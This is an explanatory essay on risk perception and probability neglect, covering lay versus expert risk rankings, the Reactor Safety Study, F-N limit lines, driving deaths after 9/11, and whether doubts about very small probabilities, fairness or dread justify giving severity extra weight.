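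The researchers attributed this to the unequal consequences of error, since underestimating a preventable danger is usually worse than overestimating it. Suppose a resident thinks that a dam's chance of collapsing in a year lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, with each order of magnitude equally plausible. If errors in either direction are equally bad, the resident's best estimate is the middle value, 1 in 100,000. If guessing too low is 19 times as bad as guessing too high, the best estimate is about 1 in 12,600, the value that the true chance has only a 5% likelihood of exceeding. This estimate is about eight times higher, although the resident's beliefs about the dam are the same.

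Studies that vary only the size of the harm could overstate b if people think deadlier events are more probable. If the believed probability rises with the number of deaths as N^c, a response proportional to p^a × N^b will appear to have a sensitivity to deaths of b + ac. Asking people how probable they think the harm is, as Sjöberg did, helps to separate the two effects. If severity had worked mainly by raising the believed probability, his probability ratings should have predicted demand for mitigation well, but they did not. The Swedes who wanted protection from a military attack also thought an attack was unlikely.

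Overestimating a probability can raise demand for protection only among people who respond to probability. An eightfold overestimate raises the response by 23% if the exponent a is 0.1, and eightfold if a is 1. Mistaken beliefs about probability can therefore explain less of people's concern the more strongly they neglect probability.

Sunstein distinguishes neglecting a probability from misjudging it because of vivid examples, and the difference can affect whether accurate figures change people's minds. Suppose two people refuse to fly after seeing news of a crash. One thinks that 1 flight in 1,000 crashes, and an accurate figure might change that person's mind. The other already accepts that the chance is under 1 in 1,000,000 and still won't fly, so they would learn nothing new from that figure. The second person might be neglecting probability, or might want to avoid several hours of anxiety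 in the air, which they would be certain to feel.

### The same risk figures with and without the word "nuclear"

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, tested how far stated risks determine which power sources people choose. They asked 1,226 Americans to put together a mix of sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone received figures for the risks of each source, but only half saw the sources' names. According to Dove (2019), in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Deployment*, both groups also learned how many people had died in the worst accident associated with each source, so the people choosing without names knew that some sources could have disastrous accidents.

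People who saw the names chose an electricity supply with a nuclear share 6.6 percentage points lower. Abdulla and colleagues equate this with 40% less nuclear generation in 2050, which implies shares of roughly 16.5% without the names and 10% with them. They attribute the difference to dread, the strong fear that nuclear power evokes.

The two groups had the same p and N, so in the response rule the name must have changed either k or people's beliefs about p and N. Respondents who saw the word "nuclear" may have thought of Chernobyl and feared the accident more than another with the same toll. They may equally have doubted that the figures covered everything that could go wrong, or considered matters the figures left out, such as radioactive waste. The experiment can't separate dread from these other reasons.

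Hiding the names also removed the appeal of the other sources' names. A mix has to add up to 100%, so anyone who adds solar power because they like it must take something else out. Part of the 6.6 points could therefore come from the appeal of the word "solar" rather than fear of the word "nuclear". Hiding only the nuclear label would help to settle this, although respondents might guess the unnamed source.

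The experiment also measured what people would choose, which differs from what governments and companies build. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) noted that high costs were then a bigger obstacle to new American reactors than public fear.

Demand for protection depends on more than the hazard itself. Friedman (2014) found that Americans' differing reactions to risks had more to do with their views on the status of the victims and the proper role of government than with their grasp of the facts. This held across party and education. Sjöberg (2002) proposed that demand also depends on whether people think they could do without a technology.

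Sjöberg's example was a collision at Sandsjö in southern Sweden on 23 December 1864, when a freight train ran into a passenger train on the new line between Stockholm and Malmö. Seven people died, and newspapers discussed the accident for months, but nobody demanded that Sweden give up railways. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, many Swedes demanded an end to nuclear power, and every option on the ballot in Sweden's 1980 referendum called for phasing it out. Sjöberg suggested that railways had no good substitute in 1864, whereas people believed there were other ways to make electricity. When he later asked people how replaceable various technologies were, their answers helped explain their attitudes to most of them, though perceived risk or benefit mattered more.

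## How expert risk assessment treats the same hazards

Engineers who assess a reactor, a dam or a chemical works try to calculate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, the two numbers that lay people respond to weakly. For road traffic they can count past deaths. When a disaster has never happened, they break it down into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, then multiply and add their probabilities. They call this probabilistic risk assessment.

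### Calculating an accident that has never happened

An assessor begins by listing the ways an accident could unfold. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and traces it back to the stuck valves, failed pumps and operator errors that could cause it.

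Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, so the chance that a burst pipe leads to a melted core is 1 in 10 million a year. One melt in ten also breaches the containment building early, so the chance of an early breach is 1 in 100 million a year. If that happens, 1,000 people die when the wind is blowing towards a town, which it does one day in five, and 10 die otherwise.

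The sequence in which the wind blows towards the town has a probability of 1 in 500 million a year and contributes 0.000002 expected deaths a year. The other wind directions add 0.00000008. The assessor repeats the calculation for every other route to a melted core and adds up the results.

The assumption that the pumps fail independently matters a great deal. If something like a flood in the pump room disables both 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and every later figure in that sequence rises elevenfold. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is hard to quantify because analysts may not have thought of the flood.

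### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale use of the method was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. Sixty people worked on it for three years, using techniques from the Department of Defense and NASA.

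Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American reactors of the relevant type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 67, which is 300 times the team's figure. Nearly all the support for the 1 in 20,000 estimate therefore came from the team's event trees and fault trees.

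The Reactor Safety Study estimated deaths by combining possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations. Most core melts would kill nobody. An accident with 1,000 or more early deaths (those within about a year) had a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. The worst accident in the calculation would kill 3,300 people and had a probability of about 1 in a billion per reactor per year.

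Adding up the published probabilities gives roughly 0.005 expected early deaths a year from 100 reactors, or one death every 200 years. The study's executive summary compared early deaths from reactors with those from other disasters, and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

Including cancers that appear later greatly increases the expected deaths. For an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year, the team predicted 170 extra cancer deaths annually, mostly over a few decades. Thirty years at that rate would mean about 5,000 deaths. With 100 reactors, accidents of this size alone would therefore add about 0.5 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the early deaths. The team rightly argued that these cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that the same population would suffer each year anyway, but this doesn't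 reduce the expected harm.

### How uncertain the figures were

Rasmussen's team estimated that its death figures could be off by a factor of 4 in either direction and its probabilities by a factor of 5. Critics thought these margins were far too narrow. After Congressman Morris Udall raised misgivings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

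The group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident only that the team had greatly understated the margins of error, because the data were thin, common-cause failures were hard to measure and some of the statistics were questionable. Lewis repeated this on television, saying in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he had no reason to think the team had overstated or understated the risk itself.

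The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the criticisms in a policy statement in January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of reactor risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Probabilistic assessment now plays a major role in American reactor regulation, and the Commission says officials combine it with engineering judgement.

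The nuclear industry disagreed with Lewis about the numbers. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, argued that the study had probably overstated the risk and could have understated it by a factor of four at most. Yet Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400* (the study's report number), widened the error margins to a factor of 15 on deaths and 20 on probabilities. For accidents with 1,000 or more early deaths, the original probability range was 1 in 500 million to 1 in 20 million, and the wider one is 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 5 million.

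### F-N curves and limit lines

Expected deaths per year are the same for a plant that kills one person every year and a plant that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years. To distinguish such cases, safety engineers also draw an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The curve can only fall or stay level as N rises, because every accident with at least 100 deaths also has at least 10.

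Regulators can then draw a line that the curve should stay below:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

The constant C sets how strict the line is overall, and α sets how much stricter it becomes for larger accidents. An accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer if α = 1 and a hundred times rarer if α = 2.

Britain and the Netherlands provide the usual examples. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. Assessors commonly draw a line through that point with α = 1, which gives C = 0.01. The Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances had α = 2 and C = 0.001. Neither was an absolute limit, and Dutch authorities could depart from theirs if they justified it. Since a new planning law took effect in 2024, they have relied more on zones drawn around hazardous sites.

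| Deaths (N or more) | British line | Dutch line | Reactor Safety Study, per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

Neither line applied to American reactors, but Rasmussen's reactor would pass the British test by a factor of at least 1,000 for accidents of every size. Under the Dutch line it would pass easily at 10 deaths, sit exactly on the limit at 100 and exceed it tenfold at 1,000. The margin of error matters at 1,000 deaths, where the reactor would still fail if the true probability were 5 times lower than the estimate but would pass if it were 20 times lower.

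The two hypothetical dams, A (a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse, with 1,000 deaths) and B (a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, with 10,000 deaths), both lie on the British line. By the Dutch line, A is 10,000 times too likely to collapse and B is 100,000 times too likely.

In the response rule, a limit line has a = 1 and b = α. The Dutch guideline, with b = 2, therefore takes full account of probability and explicitly gives extra weight to the size of an accident. Lay estimates of b are well below 2, and nearly all are below 1.

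Even a line with α = 1 does not cap expected harm, because it limits each size of accident separately. Dam A has only one possible outcome and causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. A chemical works whose curve followed the whole British line from 1 death to 1,000 would cause about 0.075, more than seven times as many, yet both would be just acceptable under the line.

### How lay people and experts ranked thirty hazards

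*Rating the Risks* is the best-known comparison of lay and expert judgements. Students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty hazards, while the fifteen experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

For 25 of the hazards, the researchers had technical estimates of yearly deaths in the United States. The experts' average ratings correlated with those deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in ratings associated with deaths, about 85% for the experts and 25% to 38% for the lay groups.

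The League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty hazards even though they gave it the lowest death toll for an average year, so ignorance of death tolls alone does not explain their ratings. The researchers also asked how many times higher the toll would be in a particularly disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths and more than 25% expected at least 100,000.

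*Rating the Risks* compares these answers with the 3,300 deaths in Rasmussen's worst case. That comparison is a little unfair to the public because the 3,300 excludes later cancers, and an accident far more likely than the worst case could cause about 5,000 of those. Answers of 100,000 or more are still much higher than anything in the executive summary.

People opposed to nuclear power also expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths, according to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Someone who expects 100,000 deaths once in fifty years expects an average of 2,000 a year, more than the 1,778 Americans who died in air travel in 1969. On those beliefs, a high ranking for nuclear power follows from expected harm, without any neglect of probability. Much of the disagreement with the experts was about how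 likely an accident was and how many people it would kill.

### Dread and catastrophic potential

In 1978 the same research group, led by Baruch Fischhoff, had people rate the thirty hazards on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people run the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much gut-level dread it provokes, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and a factor analysis reduced the nine scales to two underlying dimensions, which the researchers named dread risk and unknown risk.

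The dread factor includes catastrophic potential, fatality and the gut feeling of dread. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale, but X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, did not. In *Rating the Risks*, four variables predicted the League's and students' risk ratings almost perfectly: dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the estimated deaths in normal and in disastrous years. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine scales.

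Factor analysis can't separate two possible causes of dread, though. Nuclear power may provoke dread because an accident could kill thousands at once (N) or because radiation poisoning is horrible in itself (the multiplier k). Both kinds of rating fall on a single factor, so a high dread score is compatible with strong or weak sensitivity to the number of deaths. People who already think nuclear power very risky may also rate it badly on every scale.

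Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study as closely as they could in 2013, with 83 Americans recruited online in place of League members and their husbands in Oregon. The rank order of the risks had hardly changed. Nuclear power averaged 64, behind only handguns at 77, while motor vehicles averaged 50 and X-rays 20. The same two factors appeared, but dread had more influence than before and depended more on whether people choose a risk and can control it.

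The participants also said how much safer each activity would have to become. Those who had rated risks wanted nuclear power to be 2.5 times safer and motor vehicles 7.9 times safer, even though nuclear power frightened them more. These averages are unreliable, however. The same people wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, which suggests that a few extreme answers had a large effect on the averages.

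Two further replications change the design. Chambers (2022), in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, approved one plan for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews a study's methods before the researchers collect data. This replication mainly tests a different finding from 1978, that people see beneficial technologies as less risky. Toby Wise, who reviewed the first draft, warned that with just 14 activities the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.68 or stronger, however many people took part. In the other replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, every participant rated both the risks and the benefits of 24 activities, so the researchers can look for the pattern within individuals as well as in group averages.

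### The Environmental Protection Agency's two lists

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar gap when it compared the public's ranking of environmental problems with that of its own experts. According to *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), four of the public's top five health worries were nuclear accidents, radioactive waste, hazardous waste sites and water pollution from industry. The experts rated none of these four as "high". Indoor air pollution and indoor radon, which the experts did rate high, were at the bottom of the public's list.

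The EPA noted with some concern that its own budget and policies seemed to follow the public's list. The experts had not ranked the two nuclear items, perhaps because they considered them negligible or because other agencies regulate reactors. The disagreement over radon and indoor air is more informative because both groups ranked those, and it fits the finding that radon provokes little outrage.

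### Weak points in the comparison

The idea that experts and lay people judge risks differently owes much of its reputation to the fifteen experts in *Rating the Risks*. They included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, none of whom had special knowledge of hazards such as surgery or mountain climbing. Rowe and Wright reviewed such comparisons and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. Sjöberg went further in 2002, calling the idea that experts' risk perception has a simple structure an urban legend.

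The experts' profession probably matters more to the correlation of 0.92 than their small number, which would tend to lower it because averages from small groups are noisier. Professional risk analysts learn to use "risk" to mean expected deaths, so their ratings may reflect how they understood the question. A surgeon or a reactor operator might have answered differently. The experts' agreement with the death figures also proves little about their accuracy on the rarest hazards. For nuclear power, the figures were technical estimates calculated by other experts rather than counts of actual deaths.

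The EPA exercise avoids some of these problems because its experts worked on environmental hazards professionally. But they judged the hazards from inside an agency, and the public had no reason to apply the same criteria. Neither study can show that experts would give probability full weight when their own lives or reputations were at stake.

### Experts also misjudge rare events

Experts are at their best when they have counts to rely on. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke in which experts had to go beyond counts. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers were asked to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, all seven ranges would miss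 only 1 time in 128.

A second experiment, by Fischhoff and colleagues, tested whether people notice causes missing from a fault tree. Students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures each branch caused. When the researchers removed the branches for ignition, the starting system and mischief, the share students gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of fifteen years' experience were almost as bad at noticing what was missing. Rasmussen's team, which used event and fault trees, admitted that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but thought an important omission unlikely. The mechanics' results are a reason to be less confident of that.

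After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain that they had solved the dam's construction problems. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that about 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure.

The physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, drew a more general conclusion. Reactors are so complicated, he argued in 1976, that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis is large enough to make a tiny calculated probability meaningless. Suppose an assessor calculates that an accident has a probability of 1 in a billion a year. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and the true probability in that case is 1 in 100,000, the overall probability is

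0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/10,000,000

The possibility of error makes the accident a hundred times more likely than the calculation suggests. Only a better check on the analysis, rather than further improvements to the reactor, would change this result much. The same problem affects limit lines. The Dutch line allows an accident with 1,000 or more deaths only once in a billion years, and an assessor who accepts Holdren's argument could hardly show that any site meets it unless no accident there could kill that many people.

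## Whether giving severity extra weight is a mistake

Critics of the lay pattern think it costs lives. Sunstein makes the fullest case, which comes down to an argument like this:

1. Governments should spend money on protection where it reduces expected harm the most.
2. The protection people demand depends only weakly on expected harm.
3. Governments give the public much of what it demands.
4. So money goes to the wrong dangers, and people die whom it could have saved.

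The reason for following expected harm is that it saves the most people over many decisions. Suppose $10 million could either halve the chance that dam A collapses or straighten a bend in a road where one driver dies each year. The dam work would prevent 0.005 expected deaths a year and the road work would prevent one, so a country that kept choosing the dam would almost certainly lose more people. Spending should depend on how much expected harm it removes, so a danger that nobody can reduce deserves no money, however large it is.

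American courts enforce a rough version of this principle. In 1980 a plurality of the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant" risk before regulating. In 1991 an appeals court struck down an EPA rule because its costs were out of proportion to its benefits. Sunstein sees such rulings as an early, unfinished legal remedy for probability neglect.

The experiments support the claim that demand follows expected harm only weakly, provided the stated probabilities are the right ones to use. There is also some evidence that governments respond to demand. The EPA found that its own budget seemed to follow the public's list of worries.

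Sunstein calls probability neglect "quasi-rational", because a fully rational person would not treat a 1% chance as nearly equivalent to a 10% chance, let alone a 99% chance. He thinks it makes people worry too much about some remote dangers and treat others as nonexistent, even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial.

### How many people died by avoiding flights

The best-known estimate of the harm concerns Americans who stopped flying after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, cites a calculation that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. By that figure, replacing a nonstop flight with a 600-mile drive multiplies the risk by about fifty.

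Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the 12 months from October 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He raised that average by nine a month, because fatal crashes in the first eight months of 2001 had been slightly above it. There were still 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 extra deaths, six times the 256 deaths he counts aboard the four hijacked planes.

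The timing fits his explanation. From January to August 2001, Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier. The increase was about 3% over the following 12 months and then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, the increase rose from 1% to 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

Extra driving probably can't account for all the deaths, though. Americans drove about 2.8 trillion miles a year at the time, and about 1.5 people died for every 100 million miles. If the attacks increased driving by 2%, that would mean 56 billion more miles and about 840 more deaths, roughly half of Gigerenzer's figure.

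Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) doubted that the attacks caused any extra driving. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) report in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that Su and colleagues found American driving had grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1970, which made the rise in late 2001 look ordinary. Road deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, where the attacks happened. Citations for driving under the influence of drink or drugs rose there too, so Su and colleagues blamed stress for the extra deaths.

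Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded in 2012 with state-level data. Monthly driving per person in late 2001 was 27 miles higher than a year earlier, compared with an average annual rise of 10 miles in the previous five years. Ayton and colleagues report that driving increased most in states with many highways or cars per person. Traffic deaths rose where driving rose, whether or not the state was close to New York.

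In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions, and estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month over three months in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all. Gigerenzer's method gives a total of 336 for those three months, about a third of their estimate for the same period. Most of the studies find extra deaths, but their estimates vary widely.

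The harm done by such fear also depends on what people do instead. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. But López-Rousseau found, in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, that they did not move to the roads, and road deaths fell. Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling after the London bombings of July 2005. There were 214 more cyclist casualties than expected in the second half of the year, while car casualties did not rise.

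Even if 1,595 is the right number, probability neglect may not have caused all those deaths. Travellers in October 2001 did not know how likely another hijacking was, and many may have thought it much more likely than it turned out to be, which is a different mistake. Others may have driven to avoid the new airport queues. These studies used traffic totals, which don't show why people drove or whether those who died would otherwise have flown.

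### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Most experiments compare people's answers with a stated probability. The comparison is fair only if a sensible person would believe that figure. Holdren's argument about reactors, that a mistake in the analysis may be more likely than the accident, applies to any very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give it a general form:

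P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. In their example, that probability is 1 in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The overall probability of disaster is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

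Now suppose that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 if the reasoning is flawed, and compare reports on two plants:

| Stated probability | Contribution if the reasoning is sound | Contribution if it is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 0.0001 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

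The stated probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, but the totals differ by only about 10%. Someone who valued risks exactly by their expected harm would therefore pay about 10% more to remove the larger one. A researcher who used the stated probabilities would calculate an exponent a of about 0.01 and conclude that this person showed almost complete probability neglect.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong.

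Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. Before it opened, physicists put the chance that it would produce a form of matter that could consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

The safety case had a gap because it relied on planets and stars having survived similar natural collisions for billions of years. Nobody could be alive on a planet that had not survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk lower, at under 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, and the chance of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest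 number in the formula to estimate.

The problem is worse when the stated probability is smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, speaking of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physics is wrong.

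Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a probability estimate of 1 in a billion should raise it, because practically any correction to a figure that small will be upward. They also argue that this doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

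Checking also reduces the doubt. Suppose a second, independent argument supports each plant's figure and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The two arguments are then both flawed only 1 time in a million. The risk at the plant with a stated risk of 1 in a million stays at about that level, while the other's rises to about 1.1 in 100 million, so the difference is about ninetyfold again.

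This kind of doubt justifies some of the similar payments for very different risks in the chemical plant experiments. If the risk estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, premiums for stated risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 should differ about twofold instead of a hundredfold. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 100, they should differ by only about 10%. But people also offered about the same for risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000, and those premiums should differ about sixtyfold even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Doubt also doesn't justify the payments of students who overpaid for insurance in the poker chip experiment, because they watched the experimenter count the chips into the bag.

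In 1989 the economist Kip Viscusi proposed that people routinely adjust stated probabilities in this way. In his account, called prospective reference theory, they treat a stated probability as imperfect evidence and blend it with what they already believed:

believed probability = w × stated probability + (1 − w) × prior belief

Here w is the weight a person gives to the stated figure. Suppose someone thought that plants like this had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, and w is 90%. If the stated risk is 1 in 100,000, they will believe it is about 1.9 in 100,000. If the stated risk is 1 in 10,000,000, they will believe it is about 1 in 100,000. Their payments would then differ by less than a factor of two. Viscusi's account also helps explain why people pay extra for complete safety, because someone who accepts a stated risk of zero drops their prior belief altogether.

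Blending is a sensible way to treat imperfect evidence, but the result depends on how accurate the prior belief is. Someone whose prior comes from films about meltdowns will overestimate the danger of every reactor, including the safest. Researchers could in principle tell blending from neglect, because only people who blend should respond more strongly to a probability when they trust its source more.

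This defence only requires lay people to remember that experts make mistakes, not to know any formulas. Hansson (2000) writes in *Seven Myths of Risk*, "It cannot be a criterion of rationality that one takes experts for infallible."

### Values that a count of deaths leaves out

Slovic and others defend the public on different grounds. They argue that lay people care about more than expected deaths, including whether people chose the risk, whether they can control it, who benefits from it and whether it could kill many people at once. In their view, lay judgements of risk are therefore not failed estimates of expected deaths. Sunstein describes this as the idea that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" superior to that of experts.

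Hansson thinks it matters a great deal whether people take a risk, run it or impose it on others. Adding up total risks and total benefits also conceals who gets each. A polluting factory in Sweden might bring the country more wealth than the illness it causes would cost, while its neighbours suffer all the illness and receive little of the wealth. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which others may normally override only in that person's own interest. Anyone who wants to expose a particular neighbour to pollution must then justify exposing her, and can't simply argue that the overall balance is acceptable.

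These are good reasons to treat some hazards as worse than others with the same expected harm. They can justify a larger multiplier k for nuclear waste, which companies impose on people, than for radon, which seeps in naturally, but they don't justify a low exponent a. A factory that exposes Ms Smith to a 1 in 10 chance of cancer wrongs her far more than one that exposes her to a 1 in 100,000 chance. Probability would be irrelevant only if she had a right never to face any risk from others, and such a right would forbid anyone to drive past her house.

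Consent and fairness are also irrelevant to the experiments in which students chose between drugs with different side effects, because the students imagined taking the drugs themselves and nobody was imposing a risk on anyone else.

Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard. But he argues that when people consider how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is, they are thinking less clearly than experts who count expected deaths.

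The argument later turned to culture and democracy. Replying to an essay by Kahan and Slovic, Sunstein argued that cultural worldviews affect factual beliefs largely through "bounded rationality", the ordinary limits of human reasoning, because people copy the beliefs of those around them and let moral commitments influence how they see the facts. He thought that democracies should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade judgements of risk, including those of experts, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular fears as bounded rationality.

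In principle, someone who still objects to a reactor after accepting the experts' odds is expressing a value, while someone who would drop the objection was mistaken about the facts. In practice, worldviews may also influence which experts people believe, so someone may never accept the odds. Surveys that ask only how much people fear a hazard can't show whether their objections come from values or factual mistakes.

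### Unknown probabilities and mass deaths

Calculating expected harm requires a probability. Sunstein concedes that when nobody can supply one, people might do well to focus on the worst case and follow the minimax rule, which he calls maximin. This is a reasonable defence of people who focus on the worst case for a new technology with no track record.

Minimax often gives little guidance, however. A traveller in October 2001 could die in a plane or in a car, so the worst outcomes were equally bad and the rule gave no reason to prefer the car. If a country has to choose between two energy sources that could both lead to disaster, the answer depends on which worst case people happen to imagine.

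In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed a more limited rule, the anti-catastrophe principle. If a danger could be catastrophic and regulators can't reliably assign it a probability, they should take special precautions, look for the cheapest ones that work, and count any new dangers those precautions create. Driving long distances to avoid hijackers would fail that last test because it adds the risk of dying in a crash.

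People can also take full account of probability while giving mass deaths extra weight, as the Dutch limit line does. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) defend a stronger reaction to mass deaths in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*. They compare an event that kills 100 people at once with a risk that kills 10 people a year for ten years, and argue that the sudden event harms a population more over time.

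In a simplified count that ignores births and other deaths, the victims of the sudden event lose 1,000 years of life over the ten years. The victims of the slow event lose about 500, because they live an average of five years longer. The relative difference shrinks over a longer period, and after fifty years the totals are 5,000 and about 4,500.

McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, criticise that measure partly because it depends on the period chosen, and offer an evolutionary explanation instead. A gene's success depends on how fast its copies multiply in the long run, and a disaster that kills many carriers at once slows this more than the same average number of scattered deaths. If a disaster kills a share q of the carriers, each of those deaths counts as much as α scattered ones:

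α = −ln(1 − q) / q

α is about 1.5 if the disaster kills 60% of the carriers, but only 1.005 if it kills 1%. A dam collapse that killed 1,000 people in a country of millions would therefore get practically no extra weight. The formula might help to explain why people dread mass deaths, if early humans lived in small groups that one storm could nearly wipe out. It doesn't show that the dread is sensible now, and McNamara and colleagues write that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense today unless a traveller is flying with a large share of their close relatives.

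### Whether people may ignore a tiny risk

Some people dismiss tiny risks altogether, which also departs from judging risks by expected harm. Even a minute probability can produce a large expected harm if the possible harm is large enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the resulting principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability that should cause concern.

The main objection to giving severity extra weight is what philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". By this reasoning, people should hand their wallets to any stranger who threatens a large enough catastrophe, because a tiny chance that the threat is real, multiplied by an enormous harm, outweighs the money. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which applies the principle to AI, answers that the objection is irrelevant in that case because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

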